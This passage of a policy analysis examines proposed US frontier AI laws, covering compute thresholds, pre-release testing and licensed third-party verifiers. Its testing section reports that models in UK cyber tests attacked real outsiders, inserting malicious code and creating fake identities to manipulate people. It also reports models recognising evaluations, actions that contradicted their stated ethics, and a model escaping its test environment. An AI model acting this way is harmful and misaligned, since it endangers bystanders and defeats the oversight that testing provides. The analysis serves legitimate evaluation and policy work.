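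They think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug does not normally become more dangerous because of what its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the product. A sound financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. Several of their examples of similar risks at AI companies are persuasive. A company might let a foreign state steal the method for training a powerful model, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of them over a compute threshold. It might also have a highly capable agent with no specialist knowledge of biology and a weaker model with that knowledge, which could be more dangerous together than either is alone. A rule about the properties of individual models would miss all of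 these risks.

A company rule also removes the need to decide when a modified model counts as new. The developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in its systems, regardless of which ones it counted as separate models.

One objection is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat commonly controlled firms as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot in an industry with so few companies. They concede that they have no very good answer to the other objection, which is that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies that matter if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) gives a reason to expect that spread. In its model of AI progress, each extra unit of computation yields less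 improvement than the last, so cheaper models gradually close the gap with the largest.

Their claim that spending thresholds would need less frequent revision is also doubtful, because the leading companies' spending changes quickly even though the list of leading companies changes slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

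### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines the approaches, using compute to determine whether a company is covered and money to determine how extensive its obligations are. The table is based on the bill's July 2026 text and Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. All dollar figures include affiliates and cover the preceding 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
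|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each newly deployed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | The above, plus a published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration and regular summaries of risk from internal use |
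| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

Fifty million dollars over three years is about $17 million a year, far below the $500 million a year in the state laws. The spending test therefore mainly determines which companies fall in the middle tier. It counts money spent on training, modification, security and evaluation, however the company accounts for it.

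A company must pass both tests, so a developer with billions from investors and no product stays in the bottom tier whatever it spends. If it never deploys a model, it has no model reports to publish and owes the government only incident reports. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover such a company. Its threshold is 10^25 operations plus either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Accepting research spending as an alternative to revenue is an improvement, and Congress could adopt it without the lower compute figure.

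The definition of an affiliate also has a gap. It covers firms that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting slip, but it would let a company's lawyers argue that such a subsidiary is not an affiliate, in the situation the rule exists to prevent.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The official must review at least every two years whether an increase is warranted.

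There is a good argument for letting officials raise the thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, a sixteenfold rise in two years. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Without an increase, a regime meant for a few exceptional models would cover hundreds. Letting officials raise the thresholds but not lower them would also reassure smaller companies that only Congress could extend the law to them.

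But the compute needed for any given ability is falling as researchers find better algorithms and training data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast. Epoch AI has found that the requirement halves about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold drop each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the drop was about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found a drop of about threefold a year, but in the cost of running models, so their figure supports the others only indirectly.

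A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk. For each level of ability, the paper took successive models that reached that score with the least training compute so far, fitted a trend to them, and then averaged the trends across levels. The average depends on subjective weights, and the sample leaves out proprietary models whose compute is unknown. In the discussion under the paper, the author defended the result by pointing to three ability levels unaffected by some disputed models, where the yearly improvement was still 16 to 26 times.

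The table applies these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Even at the slowest rate, by the first two-yearly review a developer could match a model at today's threshold with about an eighth of the compute, and the law would not cover the new model. These rates describe benchmark scores, and dangerous abilities may not follow them exactly, but the difference would have to be enormous to justify the one-way rule.

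Whether the gap matters depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the concern is new abilities, they will probably appear first in the largest models, which a rising threshold would still cover. If the concern is a fixed ability, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold needs to fall. The bill addresses both concerns, and under its criteria the official must consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the threshold. Letting the official move the threshold in either direction, with a public justification and a notice period for any reduction, would fit those criteria better. The EU already lets the Commission amend its compute threshold, and lets a developer above the threshold argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. Anthropic's framework proposes a yearly review of coverage and, eventually, a capability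 threshold as well.

### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger one. Training a student with 3 × 10^10 parameters on 10^13 tokens, for example, takes 1.8 × 10^24 operations. That is under 2 percent of the American threshold, yet the student may gain much of the larger model's ability. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but Maldonado reports that the March 2026 amendments replaced that provision with California's language.

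The FRONTIER Act doesn't close this gap for its biggest companies either, because it sets tiers by company but many of the duties still depend on the model. A large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its frontier models, and a distilled model below 10^26 is not a frontier model.

Fine-tuning could bring too many developers under the bill, because it adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later modification. If a university laboratory spends a few thousand dollars adjusting a published model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, the adjusted version exceeds the threshold, and on one reading the laboratory becomes a frontier developer. A sensible rule would count only the modifier's own compute, with an exception for changes that remove safeguards or add dangerous knowledge.

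### Models that a company uses only internally

A law that applies only after public release would miss a developer's newest models while the developer kept them to itself. The FRONTIER Act would cover a company from the start of training, require large developers to assess the risks of internal use, and allow emergency orders to restrict that use. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made the case for the bill by pointing out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. By August, another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

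The weak point is the bottom tier, whose companies do not have to submit regular summaries of internal risk. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses its best model to design the next one might be among the riskiest developers in the country, yet officials would hear from it only after an incident.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Oversight of an open-weight model depends mainly on what happens before release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas a company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers. The FRONTIER Act gives releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a report, but it may publish the report and the weights at the same time, which is too late for the report to prevent anything. Requiring the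 assessment some weeks earlier would be a modest change, and for models near the threshold it would probably achieve more than any power to act after release.

The bill applies to entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so a Chinese company that sells access to a frontier model in the United States would owe the same reports as an American one. It would be harder to check that company's compute figures, or to collect a penalty if it had no American staff or assets. Chips offer some leverage. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests making access to the newest ones conditional on joining an oversight scheme, though this works only while the developer needs those chips and can't get them elsewhere.

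Once a foreign developer puts a model's weights online, an American hosting company can offer the model to customers. The bill's emergency orders apply only to frontier developers, so they would not cover a host that has never trained a frontier model. Because these hosts are within US jurisdiction, the law could be extended to those above a certain size, but this would not affect copies that people run on their own machines.

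## What should testing before release involve, and what can it show?

Most of the federal proposals would require someone to test a covered company's newest models, usually before the public can use them. Testing before release is meant to establish what harm a model could help a person do, and how well its safeguards would prevent that harm, while the developer can still change the model. The methods are only a few years old, and they produce fairly solid evidence about hacking but much weaker evidence about loss of control.

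### How an evaluation works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that changed US policy in spring 2026. The published results are unusually clear, so they make a good example.

What testers can find depends on the access they have. They can use the ordinary customer interface to learn what a customer could do, but they need a version without the safeguards to learn what a thief could do with stolen weights. In a September 2026 post about incidents in its own testing, Anthropic described testing without safeguards as standard for cybersecurity evaluations. Testers may also ask to read the model's step-by-step reasoning, which can help explain why it did something. They also need enough time, because a team will try fewer approaches in three days than in a month.

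Testers then check for dangerous abilities. AISI used capture-the-flag tasks, in which testers hide text inside a deliberately vulnerable system and the model has to break in to read it. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to the summary in AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026).

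Carrying out an attack takes more than solving separate puzzles, so AISI also tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

A model's ability to help with dangerous biological work is harder to test, since nobody can responsibly let it guide a novice through making a real pathogen. Testers instead use stand-ins, such as questions about why a laboratory procedure failed or practical work with a harmless organism, and then have to argue that the stand-in resembles the dangerous task.

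Testing should also include attacks on the model's safeguards. A red team looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The most useful result is how much effort a jailbreak takes. If an amateur can find one in ten minutes, the safeguards offer little protection. If it takes specialists several weeks, the safeguards will stop most criminals, at least until somebody publishes the jailbreak. Testing a model only with its safeguards off doesn't show how the product that ordinary customers use will behave.

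Testers also need to know what people can do without the model. For The Last Ones, the estimate was 20 hours of human work. An uplift trial gives a better comparison by randomly assigning volunteers to attempt a task with or without the model's help. Suppose 12 of 60 volunteers (20 percent) succeed with only the internet, and 21 of 60 (35 percent) succeed with the internet and the model. The 95 percent confidence interval for that 15-point difference runs from about minus 1 to plus 31 points, so even with 120 volunteers it would be unclear whether the model helped at all. Larger trials cost more and may take longer than a release schedule allows.

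Someone then has to judge how much real-world risk the test results indicate. Three takeovers in ten attempts is alarming, but a real company might have staff who would notice the intruder, and the model's safeguards might stop most people from trying. The judgment is easier to defend if the developer or regulator wrote down beforehand which results would call for stronger safeguards. Otherwise, a company that wants to launch on schedule can usually find a reason why a bad result doesn't apply. The testers report to the developer, which can fix the problems they found, and in some arrangements also to the government or the public.

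### Why a clean result is weaker evidence

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than they can show that it lacks one. Mythos Preview took over the simulated network three times, so it has that ability. If it had failed every time, it might have lacked the ability, or the testers might have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little computation. In the latter case, a more patient attacker might have succeeded with the same model.

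Chance also matters. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten will fail ten times in a row about 35 percent of the time, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. If a model fails all *n* attempts, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its success rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 26 percent for 10 attempts and 3 percent for 100. A 3 percent success rate would be enough for an attacker who can run a model thousands of times. The formula also accounts only for chance, and assumes that the attempts are independent and that the testers set the model up as well as an attacker would.

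Measuring partial progress gives earlier warning than recording only a pass or fail. No model before Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown only failures, even though Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, half of the total. Results that show no dangerous capability also go out of date quickly. On the expert-level tasks, models went from no successes to a 73 percent success rate in about a year.

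Positive results are also uncertain. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent, and it would probably be lower against a network with active defenders. Still, a bad result is a good reason to require stronger safeguards before release, while a clean one mostly justifies release with continued monitoring.

### Whether a model would misbehave

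To assess the risk of loss of control, testers need to know what a model would do as well as what it could do. AISI describes tests of how a model would behave as "still nascent", and says that finding out whether a model will misbehave when it has the opportunity is a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring its abilities.

AISI tried some of these methods on three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. In simulations, the models worked as coding assistants inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. The testers found no confirmed sabotage. A later study covered four newer Claude models, including Mythos Preview, and again found no unprompted sabotage, according to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*.

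This is less reassuring if the models recognised that the scenarios weren't real. In the earlier study, both Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 could distinguish an evaluation from real use. Car regulators met a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that often look like tests.

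### The July 2026 test and its replay

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from an accident in AISI's own cybersecurity testing. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI made 122 test runs with seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated corporate networks for practice attacks, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking. They had not told the models to stay off the internet.

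In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. Agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to manipulate people. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, agents sometimes took the harmful route immediately, even though they had instructions for solving the task as intended.

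AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. It reported in its technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, that the attempts were unsuccessful and that it knew of no real-world harm.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent. If every run had carried the same risk, a team that made only ten runs would have had a 43 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. But the risk was concentrated in one model, so the result also depended on which models the team tested.

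At first AISI could not tell when the agents understood they were acting in the real world, or whether they believed the scenario was fictional. It later replayed the scenario and published the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when the researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often said it would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

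The replay weakens the explanation that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought no real people were involved, but doesn't rule it out, since the model may not have believed what the researchers told it. Anthropic's own incidents are a reason for caution, because Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In four cases, its testing setup told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, while a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

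The most useful finding for anyone designing a test is probably that Mythos 5's actions didn't match its answers. An evaluation that only asked the model about right and wrong would have produced a reassuring report, so testers have to give a model tasks and watch what it does.

The improvement in newer models is hard to interpret because the published results don't show whether better training made them less willing to attack or they became better at spotting tests. Observing models during a developer's daily work is a partial remedy. They have fewer clues there that they are being tested, though evaluators can't create dangerous opportunities as freely. At a Senate hearing on September 30, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use. He also wanted developers to preserve agents' "chain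 of thought", their written reasoning, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

The incident also exposed a conflict between realism and safety. Internet access put outsiders at risk, but removing it would have given the model another clue that it was in a test. A law that makes testing compulsory should therefore set containment rules for testers as well as developers. It could, for instance, allow connections only to tester-controlled copies of real websites and require someone to watch high-risk runs live. The case doesn't show how often models would do this in ordinary use, when their safeguards are on. AISI said it had no clear indication that the same activity would occur outside testing.

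### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), contains the strictest testing duty before Congress. It would give the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers of advanced AI systems would have to take part and, on request, give the department whatever it needed for the testing, which could include code, training data, model weights and details of the training method.

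The department would run classified tests, including attacks at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected in the real world, and would give each developer a formal report. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

A developer that refused to take part could not lawfully release its model. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year, which is far above the state maximums.

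The bill has no pass mark, however. The ban on release applies to developers that do not take part or do not hand over materials, so a developer that cooperated fully could receive a terrible report and still release the model. The bill also does not make clear when a developer has done enough to count as taking part. If the department took a year over its tests, a developer might not know whether it could release the model before they finished.

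The scope is also too broad for a testing programme. The department would assess the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control and foreign adversaries using a model as a weapon, but also a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. No test of an unreleased model can measure its effect on the labour market, because that depends on how employers use it. Demanding a model's weights would also give spies another place to steal them from, unless the department ran its tests on the developer's own computers.

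The bill had been with the Senate Commerce Committee for almost a year when the hacking incidents revived interest in it. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). No vote had taken place by the end of the month. Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had also stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

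On September 29 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass a different testing bill, which would give a new AI Safety Board access to models at least 45 days before release. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting. Cruz argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). At the hearing the next day, Blumenthal was still urging senators to support the Energy Department programme.

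### Three other designs

OpenAI's blueprint would also make government testing compulsory, but CAISI would do the testing. Before public release, it would evaluate the most capable models' abilities, the strength of their safeguards and the remaining risk. It could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set in law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

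Without a deadline, an agency short of staff could hold up a harmless product for months, and an administration could delay a company it disliked without giving a reason. But Khan points out that the deadline makes the requirement only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. If the clock started when a developer announced its model, the developer could also gain by cooperating slowly. Congress could fix that by starting the clock only when CAISI has working access to the final version, and by stopping it whenever the developer holds up the work. It could also require the developer to tell the public if the evaluation was unfinished. OpenAI's duty would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, so without a fixed date it might never begin.

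Anthropic's framework relies less on the government. Developers would test their own models for risks involving biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could make any of these worse. They would also have to start using a qualified independent evaluator regularly within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would get unredacted risk reports and access to the developer's most capable models, and would publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims.

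This review is tied to the developer's six-monthly risk reports rather than to each release. A developer could therefore release a much more capable model between reviews after testing it only in-house. It would have to publish the test results with the model, but outsiders might not have checked them. Requiring the evaluator to examine any model materially more capable than its predecessors before that model is released would close this gap.

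Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six AI safety principles on October 7, but no legislative text. Under these principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, would set standards for frontier models, and the government and third parties would test models "continuously". A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might be suited to testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape. This division makes sense because the weapons tests depend on classified knowledge and much of the research on deceptive models happens outside government. Roll Call noted that the principles could set the tone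 for the committee if Democrats won the Senate in the midterms and Cantwell returned as chair.

| Design | Who tests | When | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, with outside assessors where feasible | Before release, and possibly from the start of training | A developer that has taken part may release the model |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Before release, within a legal deadline | The developer decides, and publishes its response |
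| Anthropic's framework | The developer, with regular review by an independent evaluator | Around major releases and every six months | Congress chooses from several options, including limits on release |
| Cantwell's principles | Government and third parties | Continuously | Not yet decided |

The evidence best supports continuous testing, because clean results go out of date and developers change models and add tools after release. Its main drawback is the workload, since testers would have to keep retesting old models while new ones arrived. A reasonable compromise would be a full evaluation before a major release, and shorter ones after significant changes or when someone discovers a new method of attack.

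### Dangers without an agreed measure

All of these designs assume that testers know what to measure. Khan objects that testers do not know this for loss of control or for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Neither danger has an accepted measurement, and Khan argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot yet define cannot bind anyone. Even tests for cyber and weapons risks lack agreed methods.

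OpenAI acknowledges in its blueprint that policymakers lack reliable ways to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. It proposes that CAISI work urgently with developers, academics and security agencies to create them.

One reply is that a test can be informative before everyone agrees on it. The Mythos Preview evaluation gave officials a good reason to worry about hacking, although other institutes might have built a different network or counted the steps differently. Congress could begin with cyber and biological tests and add others as methods improve. This answers the objection for the more familiar dangers, but not for the ones Khan considers central.

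Evaluators can test for loss of control by counting specific acts, without a general definition of the term. AISI, for example, recorded that agents had acted against real outsiders in 10 of 122 runs. Other evaluators could count how often a model ignores an instruction to stop or tries to disable monitoring. These counts depend heavily on the scenario, so a developer could lower its numbers by choosing scenarios less likely to prompt such acts. The government or an independent evaluator should therefore choose the scenarios and keep some of them secret.

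Recursive self-improvement is harder to test for because it concerns the whole company as well as the model. A regulator could ask what share of research tasks AI agents complete without human help, or how long a typical project takes compared with a year earlier. Neither figure would be conclusive, because AI could write nearly all of a company's code while progress still depended on scarce chips or on human decisions about which experiments to run. But a sharp change in several such figures would be worth knowing about, even without an agreed threshold for danger.

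The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would similarly have the Energy Department collect test results first, then recommend standards and possible licensing rules to Congress within 360 days of enactment. That is probably too little time for the hardest measurements, but the bill also requires yearly updates.

Khan also worries about who would design the measures, because OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the companies being examined. Developers have the models and much of the expertise, so excluding them would produce worse tests, but they would have an interest in measures that make their products look safe. Khan notes that the government could instead acquire the access, methods and talent to evaluate models on its own. Until it does, Congress could require developers to provide access and share data. Any pass mark for loss of control or recursive self-improvement could wait for a public rulemaking,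 in which outside researchers could challenge the companies' preferred measures.

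## Who should check the developers' work?

Better measures would not settle who should apply them. Developers now do most of this work themselves, and nearly every serious federal proposal would add an outside checker. The proposals differ on what the checker must decide, who chooses the checker and who pays the checker.

### Following the plan and being safe enough

A checker can assess whether a company followed its own safety framework or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can follow its framework and still leave an unacceptable risk.

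Suppose a developer promises in its framework to have a hired team try to jailbreak each new model into answering questions about biological weapons, and to delay the release if the team succeeds within 20 hours. The team succeeds after 26 hours, and the company releases the model. A compliance auditor confirms the hours in the log and passes the company. Someone judging the remaining risk could reasonably call the release a mistake even though the company kept every promise. They might notice that the new model gives much better laboratory advice than the one the company had when it chose the 20-hour limit, and that once someone has found a jailbreak, others can copy it from a website in a minute.

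The two answers have also differed in a real case, though in the other direction. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks of AI automating AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold, which is what a compliance auditor would mostly care about. Both findings can be right, since an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high.

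Compliance audits are still worth having. They are cheaper, two competent auditors will usually agree, and they can catch a company that skips a test. But Khan points out that the yearly audit in OpenAI's blueprint would not check whether a developer's public report was complete or its redactions justified.

### The FRONTIER Act's two checks

The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check, but the second only for the largest companies. The table is based on the bill's July 2026 text, which Rep. Lori Trahan's office published.

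| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a checker | Large and very large frontier developers | Very large frontier developers |
| What the checker decides | Whether the company "substantially complied" with its framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough |
| Government licence for the checker | No | Yes |
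| How often | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| Who gets the report first | The developer | The developer and the government at the same time |

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois, including the bans on financial ties and on fees that depend on the result. It would be somewhat more demanding because the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass by complying with a framework that required nothing. The auditor would see unredacted records, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no notes.

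An independent verification organisation is a private body that the government licenses to check AI developers' work. Applicants for a licence would submit a plan describing their benchmarks and methods, how they would keep these up to date, how they would prescribe corrections, and the qualifications of their staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. Conflict-of-interest rules would require verifiers to report their funding sources and to audit their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

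The developer would have to give its verifier timely access to unredacted materials, staff and systems, including those it uses only internally. It could impose only narrow security rules, and the verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on access. Sending that report to the company and the government at the same time is a good rule because it prevents the company from softening a draft before officials see it.

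The phrase "upon request" is a weaker point. A verifier can request only records it knows about, and the bill places no general duty on a developer to tell its verifier about changes to a model or safeguard.

### What follows from a bad report

If a report recommends corrections, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The verifier would then have seven days to say whether that is adequate. But the bill's penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day, cover failures to hire a verifier, grant access or file the required documents. They do not clearly cover a developer that answers on time but declines to fix the problem. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might cover this case, but that clause is in the part about verifiers' licences and may apply only to verifiers.

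The strongest consequence is an emergency referral. If a verifier determines that a model's safeguards fall short in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. Because the 72 hours start when the verifier makes that determination, a verifier reluctant to upset its client could delay making it.

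A verifier's fear of losing its licence should counteract this pressure. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if, for example, the verifier's plan was misleading, its independence was compromised or its methods became obsolete. The verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored. That exception would give verifiers a strong reason to put their doubts in writing.

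Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that a plaintiff can prove resulted from wilful misconduct. Some protection is probably necessary, since few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But this immunity is hard to reconcile with the best-known argument for private verifiers. In the Office of Rep. Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, praises a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under the bill, that accountability would depend almost entirely on one official's willingness to revoke a licence. If only two or three organisations held licences, the official might hesitate, because revoking one could leave a developer with nobody to check its work.

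The scheme would also start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers do not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first verifier with room for a client is licensed, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027 and that first licence came six months after the rules, the duty would begin in mid-2029.

### Can anyone apply the standard?

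Verifiers would judge developers against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Consider a model that will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year, and suppose that the only danger is an attack that would kill 10,000 people. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worthwhile, which would make the harm about $130 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk as long as

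probability of the attack × $130 billion < $20 billion

so the model passes if the yearly probability is below about 15 percent. A model with a one-in-ten chance of causing ten thousand deaths would meet the standard. Few members of the public would call that acceptable.

A second problem is that the definition compares totals. If a $50 million safeguard cut the probability from 10 to 5 percent, it would prevent $6.5 billion in expected harm, 130 times its cost, but the model would pass without it. British workplace safety law avoids this by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which in effect means they must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A similar clause would fix the most obvious fault in the bill's standard.

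Estimating the risks and benefits is the hardest part. One competent verifier might put the probability of the attack at 0.1 percent and another at 20 percent, and there is no record of past attacks to show which is right. The FDA also weighs benefits against risks, but clinical trials measure both, and the patient who takes the risk usually gets the benefit. A safety organisation also has no special knowledge of how much a model will be worth to the economy. The developer does, but it would have every reason to give a high estimate.

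In practice, verifiers would probably replace the formula with specific limits, such as how much effort a jailbreak must take or how much a model may help a novice. That would be an improvement, but each verifier would in effect set its own standard, and developers could choose the verifier whose plan suited them. The bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments. If the Under Secretary used that power to publish common limits for each danger, verifiers would only have to judge whether a company meets them, which they are better placed to do. An official whom Congress can question would then decide how much risk the public should bear.

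### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

Under the July text, the developer "retains" its verifier, meaning that it chooses the verifier and ordinarily pays it. The bill bans compliance auditors from charging fees that depend on the audit's result, but leaves verifiers' pay to later regulations. Its verification rules don't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient licensed one.

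The best evidence on this arrangement comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where plants with high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor each year. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial there with the state's pollution regulator, and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their sample was 473 plants. In the control group, plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For 233 others, the researchers changed four things:

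- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool;
- independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- and in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. False readings clustered just below the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites, apparently because their operators expected the regulator to learn the truth. Auditors who worked for plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules, so incentives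 seem to have mattered more than the auditors' character.

The trial changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of random assignment. Its setting also differs from frontier AI. A technician can check a chimney reading by taking a second one, but nobody can measure the true probability of a catastrophe and pay a bonus to whoever came closest. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants, so a regulator could spot an auditor whose readings were suspiciously low on average. That statistical check wouldn't work with roughly five frontier developers.

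But the small number of developers makes the conflict of interest worse. An accounting firm with 500 equal clients loses 0.2 percent of its income when one leaves, while a verifier with two equal clients loses half. Paying verifiers from a common fund, raised through a government levy on developers, would remove that threat and would be easy to run for five companies. The bill already allows a version of the repeat measurements, since the Under Secretary could order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. Making these checks regular, random and unannounced would bring them closer to what worked in Gujarat.

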